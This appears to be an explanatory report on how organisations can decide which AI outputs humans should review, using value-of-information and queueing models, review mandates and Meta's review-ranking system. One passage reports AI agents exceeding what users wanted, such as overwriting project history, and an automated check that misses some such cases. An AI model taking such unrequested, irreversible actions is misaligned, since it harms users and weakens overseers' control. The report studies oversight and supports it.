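An organisation can also correct an expert's answer before using it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a method that learns how to make these corrections and takes them into account when deciding whether an answer is worth paying for. On four test datasets, it cost less than seven methods that used experts' answers directly. A reviewer who is consistently too strict could therefore still be useful if a manager knows how to adjust for the strictness.

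### Information that the model lacks

People who are less accurate than a model overall can still improve on its outputs, provided they have information that the model lacks. A nurse may know that a patient stopped taking a drug yesterday, before anyone has updated the records that the model uses. A reviewer who has only those records may add very little, however skilled.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, define this kind of contribution precisely. Let R(D) be the best expected result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve knowing only the model's decisions, D. Let R(D, V) be the best expected result if they also knew V, which could be a reviewer's opinion or a fact about the case. Then

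complementary value of V = R(D, V) − R(D).

This is an upper limit on what V can add to the model's decisions. The limit is zero if V is irrelevant or if the model's decisions already reflect everything useful in V. Reversing the roles gives the value of a model's output to a person who has already formed a view.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine the right answers. Radiologists' written reports contained useful information missing from the predictions of each of five AI models, and vice versa. An organisation could make the same comparison using records of its AI outputs, its reviewers' judgements and the eventual outcomes. If the reviewers' judgements added almost no useful information for some type of output, reviewing it would be a poor use of their time.

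People may not use available information well. In data on detecting deepfake videos, a model's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the model's predictions before giving a final answer, their answers contained only about 30%, so they would have done better by adopting the predictions.

Showing people where their information differs from a model's can help. In one study, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. The model used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised so that people could not easily interpret them. Its predictions reduced people's average error by about 6 percentage points, and by 6.9 points when an explanation also highlighted where the model had information that people lacked. The equivalent for a review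 might be a list of information the model lacked, such as a phone call with the patient or a recent change in policy.

Anthropic's automated check lacks information that the user has about what they meant. Of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version of the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user could say immediately whether they had, but the 1,053 paid testers had less of this knowledge because they were not working on their own projects. Attentive users might therefore catch a larger share of the check's misses than the testers, who caught 6 of 116. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review the agent's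 high-stakes changes to live systems.

When a person and a model rely on the same evidence, the person may count it twice. Suppose a pharmacist thinks a medication summary is as likely to be right as wrong, and a lab result then raises that estimate to an 80% chance of being right. The model has used the same lab result and also gives 80%. A pharmacist who treats the two estimates as independent would conclude that the chance is about 94%. If the right policy is to withhold summaries with more than a 10% chance of error, the pharmacist would release this one, although its true chance of error is 20%.

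Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and show how it affects people who receive advice from AI. The advice helps when the person and the AI system have little evidence in common. With more overlap, advice from a weak system can make the person's decisions worse. With a great deal of overlap, having AI advise a person is never the best choice. The person should decide alone while the system is weak, and the system should decide alone once it is strong enough. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. For a high-stakes dose, the hospital could ask the pharmacist to work out the right amount from the patient's records before opening the AI's summary.

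## Dividing limited reviewer time among many outputs

Once the hospital has estimated how much each review is worth, it must still divide a fixed number of hours among its outputs. In the six-output queue, every review took an hour, so staff could start with the most valuable and work down. Real reviews vary in length, and one long review can take up the time needed for several short ones.

Let vᵢ be the value of reviewing output i, tᵢ the hours that the review takes, and T the hours available. Let xᵢ be 1 if staff review the output and 0 if they don't. The hospital's problem is then to

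maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢxᵢ ≤ T.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, because a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit faces the same choice.

### Value per hour

The usual shortcut is to rank outputs by vᵢ/tᵢ, the value of review per hour, and work down the list until the time runs out. Suppose the invoice total (C) takes a quarter of an hour to check and the other five outputs take an hour each. Checking C is then worth $1,520 per hour, compared with $600 for the medication summary (D) and $400 for the research synthesis (F). Staff with two hours would review C and D, averting $980 in losses, and have 45 minutes left, which is too short for any other output. Reviewing D and F instead would use both hours and avert $1,000.

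The shortcut fails here only because a review has to be done whole or not at all. If staff could review three-quarters of the synthesis for three-quarters of the value, they would avert $1,280 in losses, the most possible in two hours. In general, the ranking never loses a larger share of the best possible value than the share of hours it leaves unused. A reviewer who works five hours a day and never spends more than 15 minutes on an output therefore loses less than 5%, probably much less than the loss from bad estimates of p, s and L. When there are only a few long reviews, a computer can compare every combination.

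### The price of an hour

If the staff stayed 15 minutes longer, they could review C, D and F and avert $1,380. Those 15 minutes would be worth $380.

Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its *shadow price*. In the original queue, where every review takes an hour, a third hour would go to the invoice total and add $380, and a fourth would go to the forecast and add $125. If overtime costs $150 an hour, the hospital should pay for the third hour but not the fourth.

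The shadow price supplies the review cost c that the rule for a single output took as given. If an hour of reviewer time has a price of θ, staff should review output i when

vᵢ > θtᵢ.

With two hours available, any price between $380 and $400 selects D and F. The price has little to do with wages, because spending an hour on the wrong output may mean failing to avert $400 in losses, even if the reviewer is paid $40 an hour.

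A common price for reviewer time also lets separate teams choose their own reviews without a central list. If the last hour of review averts $50 of losses in one department and $400 in another, moving an hour from the first to the second gains $350. Such gains disappear only when every department uses the same price. An organisation that doesn't know the right price can start with a guess, then raise it if reviewers run out of time or lower it if they run out of work. A common price works only for reviewers who can do each other's work. A pharmacist can't check a contract clause, so pharmacists' and lawyers' time need separate prices. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI could relieve the junior staff who used to write drafts while adding to the load on the senior staff who verify them. The price of senior time could then rise even if the organisation had hours to spare overall.

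### How long each review should last

A reviewer can also choose how much time to spend on each output. Leaving aside errors that no review could catch, a review of r hours in Bartolucci and Vivo's model has a total expected cost of

θr + pLe^(−κr),

where κ is again the reviewer's skill at checking. The first term is the cost of the time, and the second is the expected loss from an error that survives. At the start, review averts losses at a rate of κpL per hour. The rate falls as the review goes on, and the reviewer should stop when it reaches θ. That happens after

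r = (1/κ) · ln(κpL/θ)

hours. If κpL is below θ from the beginning, even the first minute costs more than it saves. Review should therefore start only when

p > θ/(κL).

Suppose κ is 2 and the stakes are $1,000. The threshold is then 0.01 if the price of time is $20 an hour and 0.05 if it is $100 an hour.

| Error probability (p) | Best review time at θ = $20 | Best review time at θ = $100 |
|---|---|---|
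| 0.02 | 0.35 hours | none |
| 0.1 | 1.15 hours | 0.35 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.96 hours | 1.15 hours |

Placing a higher value on reviewer time shortens the review of each of the two outputs that still get one by 0.8 hours. This is about 40% of the review time for the output most likely to be wrong, but 70% for the one with p = 0.1.

In this model the correction probability s depends on how scarce reviewer time is. The reviewer works on each output until its remaining error probability has fallen to the threshold, so an output with p = 0.1 leaves review with a 1% chance of error when time is plentiful (s = 90%) and a 5% chance when it is scarce (s = 50%). An organisation that measured s in a quiet month would therefore overestimate s for a busy month, even if its reviewers never tired.

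Reviewers can't correct some errors however long they work. If these errors make up a share u of the total risk, the threshold becomes θ/(κL(1 − u)). For an output like the open-ended forecast, where reviewers could correct at most 5% of errors, the threshold would be 20 times as high as for an output with the same stakes whose errors were all correctable.

### What happens when the queue grows

Bartolucci and Vivo derive the price of time from the delay that a review causes. Tasks arrive at random and wait for a single team, so every extra minute on one task makes the others wait longer. If ρ is the share of the time that the team is busy, then, other things being equal, the price of its time is proportional to

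1/(1 − ρ)².

A review team's time is four times as valuable when the team is busy 90% of the time as when it is busy 80%, and 25 times as valuable as when it is busy 50%. A team can therefore seem to be coping while its time is rapidly becoming more valuable.

The researchers worked through an example in which the only change was that risky drafts became more common. Riskier drafts need longer reviews and lead to more repairs, so the team went from being busy about 50% of the time to 62%. The chance of error needed to start a review rose from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would therefore be reviewed under the easier workload but not under the harder one. These figures come from a calculation with assumed values, and nobody has yet shown that real teams respond this strongly.

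Under the model, passing more outputs unread can be the right response when a team is overloaded. A manager who tells reviewers to be more careful, without giving them more hours or fewer outputs, is asking for something they don't have time to do. The team should mainly cut reviews of outputs with a low expected loss, rather than halve the length of every review. At $100 an hour, an output with stakes of $100,000 is worth reviewing once its error probability passes 0.05%, so the team should keep it in the queue and drop lower-stakes outputs first.

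Shorter reviews can also create work. In the table, raising the price of time from $20 to $100 cuts 0.8 hours from the review of an output with p = 0.1 and increases the chance that an error survives by four percentage points. If the same team repairs the errors that get through, and a repair takes more than about 20 hours on average, the shorter review adds more work than it saves. The team won't notice this unless it traces repairs back to the reviews that missed the errors.

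Occasional long repairs also delay every task behind them. In another of the researchers' examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, the same task requires a half-hour review and has a 15% chance of needing a much longer repair, for an average of 0.85 hours. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait before the team starts on a task is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The average wait is shorter with AI only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, which is close to the limit of what the team can handle by hand.

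If work arrives faster than the team can deal with it, the queue grows indefinitely. Bartolucci and Vivo show that moving tasks to AI can stop this growth only if review and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the work by hand, however quickly the AI produces drafts.

The model assumes a single team with constant skill and leaves out fatigue, which would lower κ over a long day. It also assumes that nobody exploits the threshold. The researchers note that an attacker who learned the threshold could aim just below it.

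### When a short review is worth nothing

The exponential curve relies on the strong assumption that the first minute of a review is the most productive. But in 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information is worth nothing. Under those conditions, the value of information must show increasing returns at some point, unless the information is worthless in any quantity.

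Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and extend it. Let V(x) be the best expected result that a person can get with an amount x of information. The slope of V at x = 0 is zero if two conditions hold:

- As x rises from zero, the probability of each finding changes smoothly.
- As x falls to zero, the person's best action settles smoothly on a single action, which is the same for every finding.

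When x is tiny, the person does almost the same thing whatever the finding is. More information changes how likely each finding is, but shifting probability between findings that lead to the same action adds no value.

The effect is easiest to see when there are only a few possible actions. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that each action is then best over a range of beliefs. Information that barely changes a person's beliefs usually leaves them within the same range, so it is worth nothing, like the worse umbrella forecast.

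In the supplier payment example, L is $900 and K is $100, so the company should withhold a payment once its chance of error passes 10%. Suppose a payment has a 2% chance of error. The reviewer's verdict starts as a coin toss and improves with time, so that after r hours it is right with probability 1 − 0.5e^(−2r), whether or not the payment is correct. After 15 minutes the verdict is right 70% of the time. An objection then raises the chance of error only to about 4.5%, so the company should still release the payment, and the review hasn't changed the decision. The verdict has to be right about 84% of the time before an objection should stop the payment, which takes about 35 minutes.

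Compare this with a reviewer who fits Bartolucci and Vivo's curve with κ = 2. This reviewer may overlook an error but never raises a false alarm, so any error they do find is certain. The table shows what one hour of each reviewer's time is worth when spent on payments of this kind:

| How the hour is spent | Reviewer who finds clear errors | Reviewer whose verdict starts as a guess |
|---|---|---|
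| One payment for 60 minutes | $15.56 | $10.15 |
| Two payments for 30 minutes each | $22.76 | $0 |
| Four payments for 15 minutes each | $28.33 | $0 |

The first reviewer should do many shallow reviews, and the second should do a few deep ones. As the price of time rises, the first should gradually shorten each review to zero. The second should spend about 72 minutes reviewing this payment when the price is just under $10.60 an hour, but shouldn't review it at all when the price is just above that. Radner and Stiglitz drew the same conclusions about information in general, that people won't buy small quantities of it and will tend to specialise in producing it.

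Later work has questioned how often the theorem's conditions hold. Chade and Schlee call their own version of the conditions strong and show by example how the result fails without them. In one example, a small amount of information usually reveals nothing but occasionally settles the matter. Its value is then positive from the start, as it is for the reviewer who finds clear errors. In another, the person begins undecided between two actions, so even the slightest evidence can decide the choice. If the payment had a 10% chance of error instead of 2%, even the reviewer whose verdict starts as a guess would do better with short reviews. Four 15-minute reviews would be worth about $142 in total, compared with $78 for a single one-hour review.

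How information accumulates also matters. Chade and Schlee compare two kinds of noisy measurement of an unknown quantity s. If the measurement is s√x plus noise, the signal strengthens very quickly as x rises from zero, and the first bit of information can be valuable. If it is sx plus noise, the signal strengthens slowly, and the first bit has no value if the condition on actions also holds. The square-root form describes averaging x independent observations, so several economists who measured information by sample size did not encounter the problem. But Chade and Schlee also give an example of increasing returns even with the square-root form, and they conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

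Whitmeyer objects that the result depends on which information the person gets. Suppose we measure information by how far we expect it to shift a person's beliefs, and that for each amount the person gets the kind most useful for their decision. The value of information then never has increasing returns, and the first small amount is always worth something, provided there is a real choice to make. If the person gets the least useful kind instead, the first small amount is almost always worthless. A short review should therefore go straight to whatever could settle the question. In one minute, a reviewer can compare the bank account number on a payment with the supplier's file, which can expose a serious error. Spending that minute on the opening lines of the invoice probably wouldn't reveal one.

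When no such check exists, Whitmeyer's proof also suggests choosing at random which outputs get more review. A team that can choose between two kinds of review can also pick between them at random, so with the average amount of review time it can get at least the average of their two values. For example, a team with an average of 15 minutes per payment gains nothing by spending 15 minutes on each one if the reviewer's verdict starts as a guess. If it instead has that reviewer spend an hour on one payment in four, chosen at random, it gains $2.54 per payment.

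An organisation could test how well its reviewers work in a short time by planting the same errors in outputs and giving different reviewers five, 15 or 60 minutes to find them. If the five-minute reviewers catch a reasonable share of the errors and raise few false alarms, short reviews are worth doing. If their objections are little better than guesses, the organisation should set a minimum review time and review fewer outputs.

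### Reviews that expected value may not trade away

Maximising the total value of review means skipping any review if the time is worth more elsewhere. Some reviews should happen regardless, because the law requires them, the person affected has a right to them, or an error would be unacceptable whatever the average loss.

To account for such requirements, the hospital sets xᵢ = 1 for every mandatory review, subtracts the hours these reviews take from T, and allocates the remaining hours by value. Suppose a rule required staff to review the contract clause (A) in the original queue. They would have one hour left for the medication summary and would avert $690 in losses instead of $1,000, so the rule would cost $310. If the mandatory reviews take more hours than the hospital has, it has to hire more reviewers or produce fewer outputs.

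The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two qualified people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

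These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, amended the Act and delayed its rules for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products.

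Individual rights can require review of a particular output. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A lender can't refuse that request on the grounds that its reviewers could avert larger losses elsewhere.

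Organisations can also set limits for critical classes of error. Lonkar proves that no weighted average can enforce such a limit. Suppose account numbers count for 10% of a document reader's score. A system that gets every account number wrong and everything else right scores 90%, which is higher than a system that is 80% accurate on everything, including account numbers. Lonkar therefore checks the limits first and uses the average only to compare systems that pass. To decide which documents can skip review, the organisation likewise considers only the confidence thresholds that keep every critical error rate under its limit and stay within the available reviewer hours, then chooses the one with the lowest total cost. If no threshold qualifies, people have to stay involved, and the organisation must not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

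An organisation needs more evidence to show that several error rates are all below their limits than to show this for one. For a single error rate, 2,995 independent error-free cases are enough to be 95% confident that it is below one in 1,000. Lonkar lists seven kinds of critical error. To be 95% confident that all seven rates are below one in 1,000, the organisation would need about 4,940 such cases for each kind, using the Bonferroni correction.

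### Should some reviews be mandatory?

The best argument for fixed requirements is that the organisation doing the calculation often doesn't bear the loss. A lender that wrongly refuses someone a small loan may lose $20 in profit, while the applicant loses the car they needed for work. If the lender counts only its own losses, L is $20 and a review is never worth its cost. The lender could include the applicant's loss in L, but it has little reason to, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

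Review requirements also stay the same when the queue grows. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the threshold for review rises with the workload, and a busy organisation can justify each increase as a sensible response to the one before. With a fixed requirement, it has to add staff or slow down instead. Requirements also don't depend on estimates of rare errors, which are the estimates most likely to be wrong.

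The argument against mandatory review quotas is that they use up hours without ensuring that anyone finds errors. Suppose a rule requires staff to review 100 decisions in ten hours, or six minutes each. A reviewer with κ = 2 would catch about 18% of the errors, and one whose verdicts start as guesses might add nothing, but the organisation would still have complied. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that most new AI rules call for a competent, trained person with authority to intervene, but that nobody says who that person is or how to enforce the requirement. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

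Some financial regulators are also sceptical. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. An organisation that is held accountable for the losses its AI systems cause has a reason to put its reviewers where they help most. But accountability after the fact works badly when victims never learn that an error occurred, or when the loss is more than the organisation could repay.

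Fixed requirements seem justified where the loss falls mainly on outsiders or where a person has a right to be heard. The case for them seems weaker where the organisation bears the loss itself. They would work better if they specified what a review has to achieve. Lonkar argues that a human checkpoint isn't sufficient evidence of safety and proposes recording how often reviewers correct errors, accept errors, change correct outputs and escalate cases they can't resolve. A regulator could require a minimum probability of correcting a critical class of error, measured with planted errors, and let the organisation work out how many hours of review that takes.

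## What one review teaches about other outputs

AI outputs often share a model, a template or a source of data, so the same mistake can appear in many of them. Ranking outputs by value per hour leaves this out because it treats them as unrelated. If a reviewer finds a shared mistake in one output, staff may be able to correct the rest without reading them. A review that finds nothing is useful too, because it lowers the estimated chance that similar outputs are wrong. The *learning value* of a review is the expected gain from better decisions about other outputs, in addition to the review's value for the output itself.

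### One template, 1,000 letters

Suppose the hospital's AI has written a template for appointment letters and will use it for 1,000 patients. The template has a 5% chance of containing a fault, such as the wrong clinic address, which would cost $60 per letter. A reviewer who spends an hour checking one letter would catch the fault 60% of the time.

For that letter alone, the review is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $60, or $1.80. But if the reviewer finds the fault before any letters go out, staff can correct the template, so the review is worth $1,800. That is three times the value of reviewing the medication summary, although a mistake in the summary would cost over 800 times as much as one in a single letter.

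Reviewing another letter from the same template would not add a further $1,800, because the earlier review has probably caught the fault if there is one. If reviewers miss faults independently of each other, n reviews are together worth

p · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) · N · L,

where N is the number of outputs that share the template.

| Letters reviewed | Total value | Added by the last review |
|---|---|---|
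| 1 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 2 | $2,520 | $720 |
| 3 | $2,808 | $288 |
| 4 | $2,923 | $115 |

With three hours, the staff should review two letters and then the medication summary, since reviewing the summary is worth $600. If they valued each letter separately at $1,800, they would review only letters. They would also value reviewing all 1,000 letters at $1.8 million, when even a perfect review of the template could save only $3,000.

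If reviewers tend to overlook the same faults, the later reviews are worth even less than the table shows.

The $1,800 also depends on timing. If half the letters have already gone out, correcting the template saves at most half as much, so people need to review a template before they start using it. The letters also have to share the fault, because finding a misspelled name in one patient's letter would do little to improve the other 999.

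Social media companies deal with this kind of repetition constantly. King and Gotimer explained in *How We Review Content* that Facebook's automated systems could act on identical reports so that its reviewers didn't have to check the same thing many times.

### Learning whether a tool is reliable

A review can also have learning value when the outputs have no fault in common. Suppose the hospital has a new tool that will write 1,000 referral letters. The staff think there is a 10% chance that the tool is unreliable, in which case it gets 20% of letters wrong. Otherwise it gets 1% wrong. A wrong letter costs $100, and writing a letter by hand costs $10.

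On these figures, the chance of an error is 2.9% per letter. Using the tool has an expected loss of $2.90 per letter, so the hospital should use it. If someone checks one extra letter and finds an error, the chance that the tool is unreliable rises to 69%, and the expected loss rises to $14.10 per letter. The staff should then write the letters by hand, which saves $4.10 on each of the 1,000. Since the check has a 2.9% chance of finding an error, its learning value is about $119. Correcting the checked letter is worth only $2.90 on average.

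The learning value is proportional to the number of letters still to come. With 20 letters left, it would be about $2.40.

Reviews can be worth more together than separately. If writing a letter by hand cost $15, one error would not be enough reason to abandon the tool. A single check would therefore have no learning value, and an organisation that considered only one check at a time would never begin. But two errors in two checks would raise the expected loss to $19.60 per letter, which is more than the cost of writing by hand, so two checks together would have a learning value of about $19.

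Learning also requires some reviews that look like poor choices. If an organisation wrongly believes that some type of output is almost always right, it will not review that type, and it will not discover its mistake. *Exploration* means choosing some cases partly for what reviewers can learn from them. (Random checks also do this, and they can be used to estimate how many errors remain.)

### How Meta ranks posts for review

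Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built exploration into a very large review system. The system ranks users' posts that risk models have flagged as possible violations of Meta's rules. It does not rank AI outputs, but the problem is similar: around 15,000 reviewers were checking over 2 million items a day in December 2021, out of billions that users shared. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe how the system chose among the flagged posts. It gave each post an *integrity value*:

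integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Severity is zero for a post that breaks no rules and higher for worse violations, such as promoting terrorism. The constant stops the system from neglecting severe posts that few people will see. For example, suppose one post has a severity of 100 and ten predicted views, and another has a severity of 1 and 50,000 predicted views. Without the constant, they would score 1,000 and 50,000. With a constant of 1,000, they score 101,000 and 51,000, so the severe post comes first. (Meta has not published the constant it uses, so this one is only an illustration.)

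The system predicts each post's severity before anyone reviews it. Many risk models score each post, but a 0.7 from one model may mean something quite different from a 0.7 from another, so the system rescales each model's scores using the severities that reviewers assigned to earlier posts with similar scores. It takes the highest rescaled score as the predicted severity. Because this prediction covers both the chance of a violation and how bad it would be, the integrity value is close to expected loss, p·L. The method assumes that reviewers always judge severity correctly, so it leaves out the correction probability.

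The system learns the true severity only of the posts that people review. To avoid neglecting types of post it knows little about, it adds a bonus for uncertainty when it rescales a score. The size of the bonus is

σ · √(log(1/δ) / Σx²),

where σ measures how far reviewers' findings vary from the predictions, δ is the accepted chance that the true value is higher still, and the sum covers the scores x of similar posts that people have already reviewed. If those scores are all about the same size, the bonus halves each time the number of reviewed posts quadruples. The prediction plus the bonus is called an *upper confidence bound*.

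Suppose two types of post have the same predicted views. The familiar type has a predicted severity of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1, and the new type has a predicted severity of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.5. The new type ranks higher, at 0.8 against 0.7. Once reviewers have seen four times as many posts of the new type as before, its bonus falls to 0.25. If its predicted severity is still 0.3, its total drops to 0.55, below the familiar type. If reviewers have found the new posts worse than expected, the predicted severity rises and the new type stays ahead.

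The bonus is only a rough substitute for learning value. It rises with uncertainty, but it doesn't depend on how many similar posts will arrive later or on whether better predictions would change their ranking.

Violations also change over time as users try to evade detection, so Meta updated its estimates every five minutes and gave less weight to older posts. After the European football championship final in 2021, racist comments aimed at Black players used emojis that were harmless elsewhere. Meta's staff wrote a simple rule to flag those emojis in discussions of football. The system could use reviews to estimate how reliable the rule was, and reduce its influence when the trend passed.

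Finally, the system ranks posts for review by how fast their integrity value is changing, instead of by the total. This adapts the cμ rule from scheduling theory. Suppose one post will get a million views spread evenly over 30 days, and another will get 100,000 in the next hour. If they are equally severe, reviewers should start with the second, although its total is smaller, because a one-hour delay allows about 1,400 views of the first post and 100,000 of the second. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that the guarantee for one extension of the rule requires the harm from waiting to be known and to grow at a steady or rising rate, whereas a post's views are unpredictable and may slow down. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), the queues in Meta's human review system rank posts by a value that depends on the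 time a review takes, as well as on predicted views and severity.

From 9 to 20 August 2021, Meta tested the new system against its previous one, which ranked posts with a single general model. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs under the old system and 963,908 under the new one. With the same reviewer capacity, the new system increased total integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Meta estimated that the old system would need about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one.

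The result suggests a real improvement, but its size is very uncertain even after two million reviews. Meta dropped three language markets (Dari, Pashto and Urdu) partway through the test because of world events. The new system both combined many risk models and added exploration, and the test doesn't separate their effects, so exploration may account for little of the gain. Integrity value is Meta's own measure, based on its predictions of views and its judgements of severity, so a 13% increase doesn't mean that users suffered 13% less harm.

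Meta (2024) has since described its priorities more generally, in an explanation updated that November. It lists severity, how quickly people are sharing a post, and the likelihood of a violation. Meta also says it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. Under an earlier approach, reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta found many of the resulting decisions of little use for training. Meta gives no figures for how much the change helped.

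### Value of information for training a model

Meta's bonus rewards uncertainty in general. Researchers at Microsoft had already shown how to estimate the learning value of a particular case directly. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, studied a program that learns to sort cases from examples that a person has labelled. They defined

value of labelling case j = J − Jⱼ − Cⱼ,

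where J is the expected loss from the program's mistakes on all cases, Jⱼ is that loss after a person labels case j, and Cⱼ is the cost of the label. Since nobody knows the label in advance, their method updates the program once for each possible label and averages the two results, weighted by how likely each label is. The researchers also noted that the value of a label depends on how often people will use the finished program.

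A test of the method used 207 voicemail messages that one person had received over eight months. Labelling cost one cent per second of message, and each mistake by the program cost $10. The program started with two labelled messages and then selected 20 more for labelling. For identifying whether the caller was personally close to the recipient, the total cost was about $519 when the program selected messages by value of information, compared with $635 when it selected them at random. For detecting calls from mobile phones, the costs were $632 and $728.

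The method made no significant difference in detecting urgent messages. The program was right only 53% of the time with either set of labels. The researchers suspected that its information about the messages, such as pitch and length, did not distinguish urgent ones well. The learning value of a review depends on whether the program can apply the finding to other cases, and here it had little basis for doing so.

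Kapoor and colleagues considered one label at a time and warned that this could end labelling too early. The problem was serious in Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. In *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012) wanted to predict when another volunteer's vote would be worth collecting. For some galaxies, even ten more votes for the same answer would not have changed the system's conclusion. Looking only a few votes ahead therefore made further votes seem worthless, even though a longer series could have corrected a mistake.

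They addressed this by simulating complete series of future votes, using patterns learned from hundreds of thousands of other galaxies. On 1,000 test galaxies, the best version matched the accuracy of collecting every vote while using 47% of them, and reached 95% accuracy with 23%. But when votes were expensive, none of the methods did better than collecting no votes. For AI outputs, the equivalent would be to plan a whole batch of checks on a new tool before deciding that checking it isn't worthwhile.

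An organisation may also have to choose between a review that helps with the current output and one that mainly helps with later ones. *Breaking Boundaries*, by Kapoor and Horvitz, describes a diagnostic policy that accounts for both benefits. Its recommendations can include collecting more data about the case at hand and about cases in the training set.

Reviews can also change which cases a model handles well. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained a model together with a value-of-information rule for when to ask a person, as in learning to defer. They compared this with the usual practice of training the model first and adding the rule afterwards.

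For the simplest models on Galaxy Zoo data, joint training reduced the total loss by between 22% and 73%, depending on the cost of asking. The average reduction fell to about 9% for models with an extra layer. The gains were smaller on images of lymph nodes that might contain cancer, and some were not statistically significant because there were only 127 images. The pathologists' errors on these images were clustered, with 68% of them in a group containing just 10% of the cases. A jointly trained model made no errors in that group, while the separately trained model had an error rate of 29%. The jointly trained model made more errors than the other in a group where the pathologists were almost always right.

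### Dividing checks among tasks

A hospital with several AI tools may want to know how reliable each one is before deciding which outputs to review. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which an organisation uses human answers to correct AI estimates of many averages. The aim is to estimate the averages accurately, not to repair individual outputs.

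Let A be the variation in human answers to a task that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. After n human answers, the variance of the estimate is A/n, so one more answer reduces it by about A/n². If accuracy on the task has importance w and each answer costs c, the benefit per dollar is

wA/(cn²).

The hundredth answer is worth about a hundredth as much as the tenth. The best allocation gives each task a number of answers proportional to √(wA/c).

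The same rule can divide checks among tools whose error rates are unknown. If a tool's error rate is p, the result of a single check has variance p(1 − p). When accuracy matters equally for two tools and checks cost the same, a tool with a 10% error rate should get about three times as many checks as one with a 1% rate. But if each error by the 1% tool costs ten times as much, a given mistake in estimating its error rate also costs ten times as much. Its w is then 100 times as large, because w applies to squared mistakes, and it should get more than three times as many checks as the 10% tool.

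Nobody knows A before collecting answers, so Ye and colleagues use a bonus for uncertainty, much like Meta's. Each answer then improves an estimate and helps to decide where the next answer should come from. In simulations with 100 tasks, their method reached the same accuracy as an equal division with 18% to 23% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%.

With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per survey question, dividing them equally was more accurate, mainly because a yes-or-no question can look easy if its first few answers happen to agree, and the method then stops asking it too soon. A tool that passes its first few checks could mislead a hospital in the same way. The hospital should probably start with an equal number of checks for each tool and adjust the numbers only after it has a reasonable record for each.

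More checks also won't help if they are of the wrong outputs. *The geometry of AI validation* (2026) considers AI systems that generate many candidates and release only the one with the highest score. Repeatedly measuring the candidates' average quality makes the estimate more precise but may reveal little about those released. Suppose 1% of candidates contain an error that earns them a top score, and the rest are correct. If the system generates 100 candidates for each task, about 63% of the outputs it releases will be wrong, but a reviewer who checked candidates at random would find errors in only 1% of them.

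### How much evidence justifies a choice of reviewer

Reviews also provide evidence about the reviewers. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) ask how much evidence an organisation needs before choosing one reviewer for a whole batch or keeping the original answers. Their reviewers are AI models, but the same question applies to people.

In one of their examples, two models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly when working alone. They then reviewed another model's answers to the same questions, 786 of which were correct:

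| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two models had similar correction probabilities, 46% and 43%, but Haiku-4-5 made about 16% of the correct answers wrong and GPT-5.4-mini about 8%. Accuracy at answering questions was therefore a poor predictor of skill at reviewing.

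To compare reviewers, an organisation has to pay for some verified answers. Bui and Mai's method stops buying them once no possible set of remaining answers could put another option ahead by more than a chosen margin. Questions on which every option gives the same answer don't need checking, because they can't affect the comparison. With a margin of one percentage point on batches of 700 questions, the method needed about 223 verified answers on average. Checking in random order took 599, but the best simple order, starting with the questions that had the most disagreement, took only 239.

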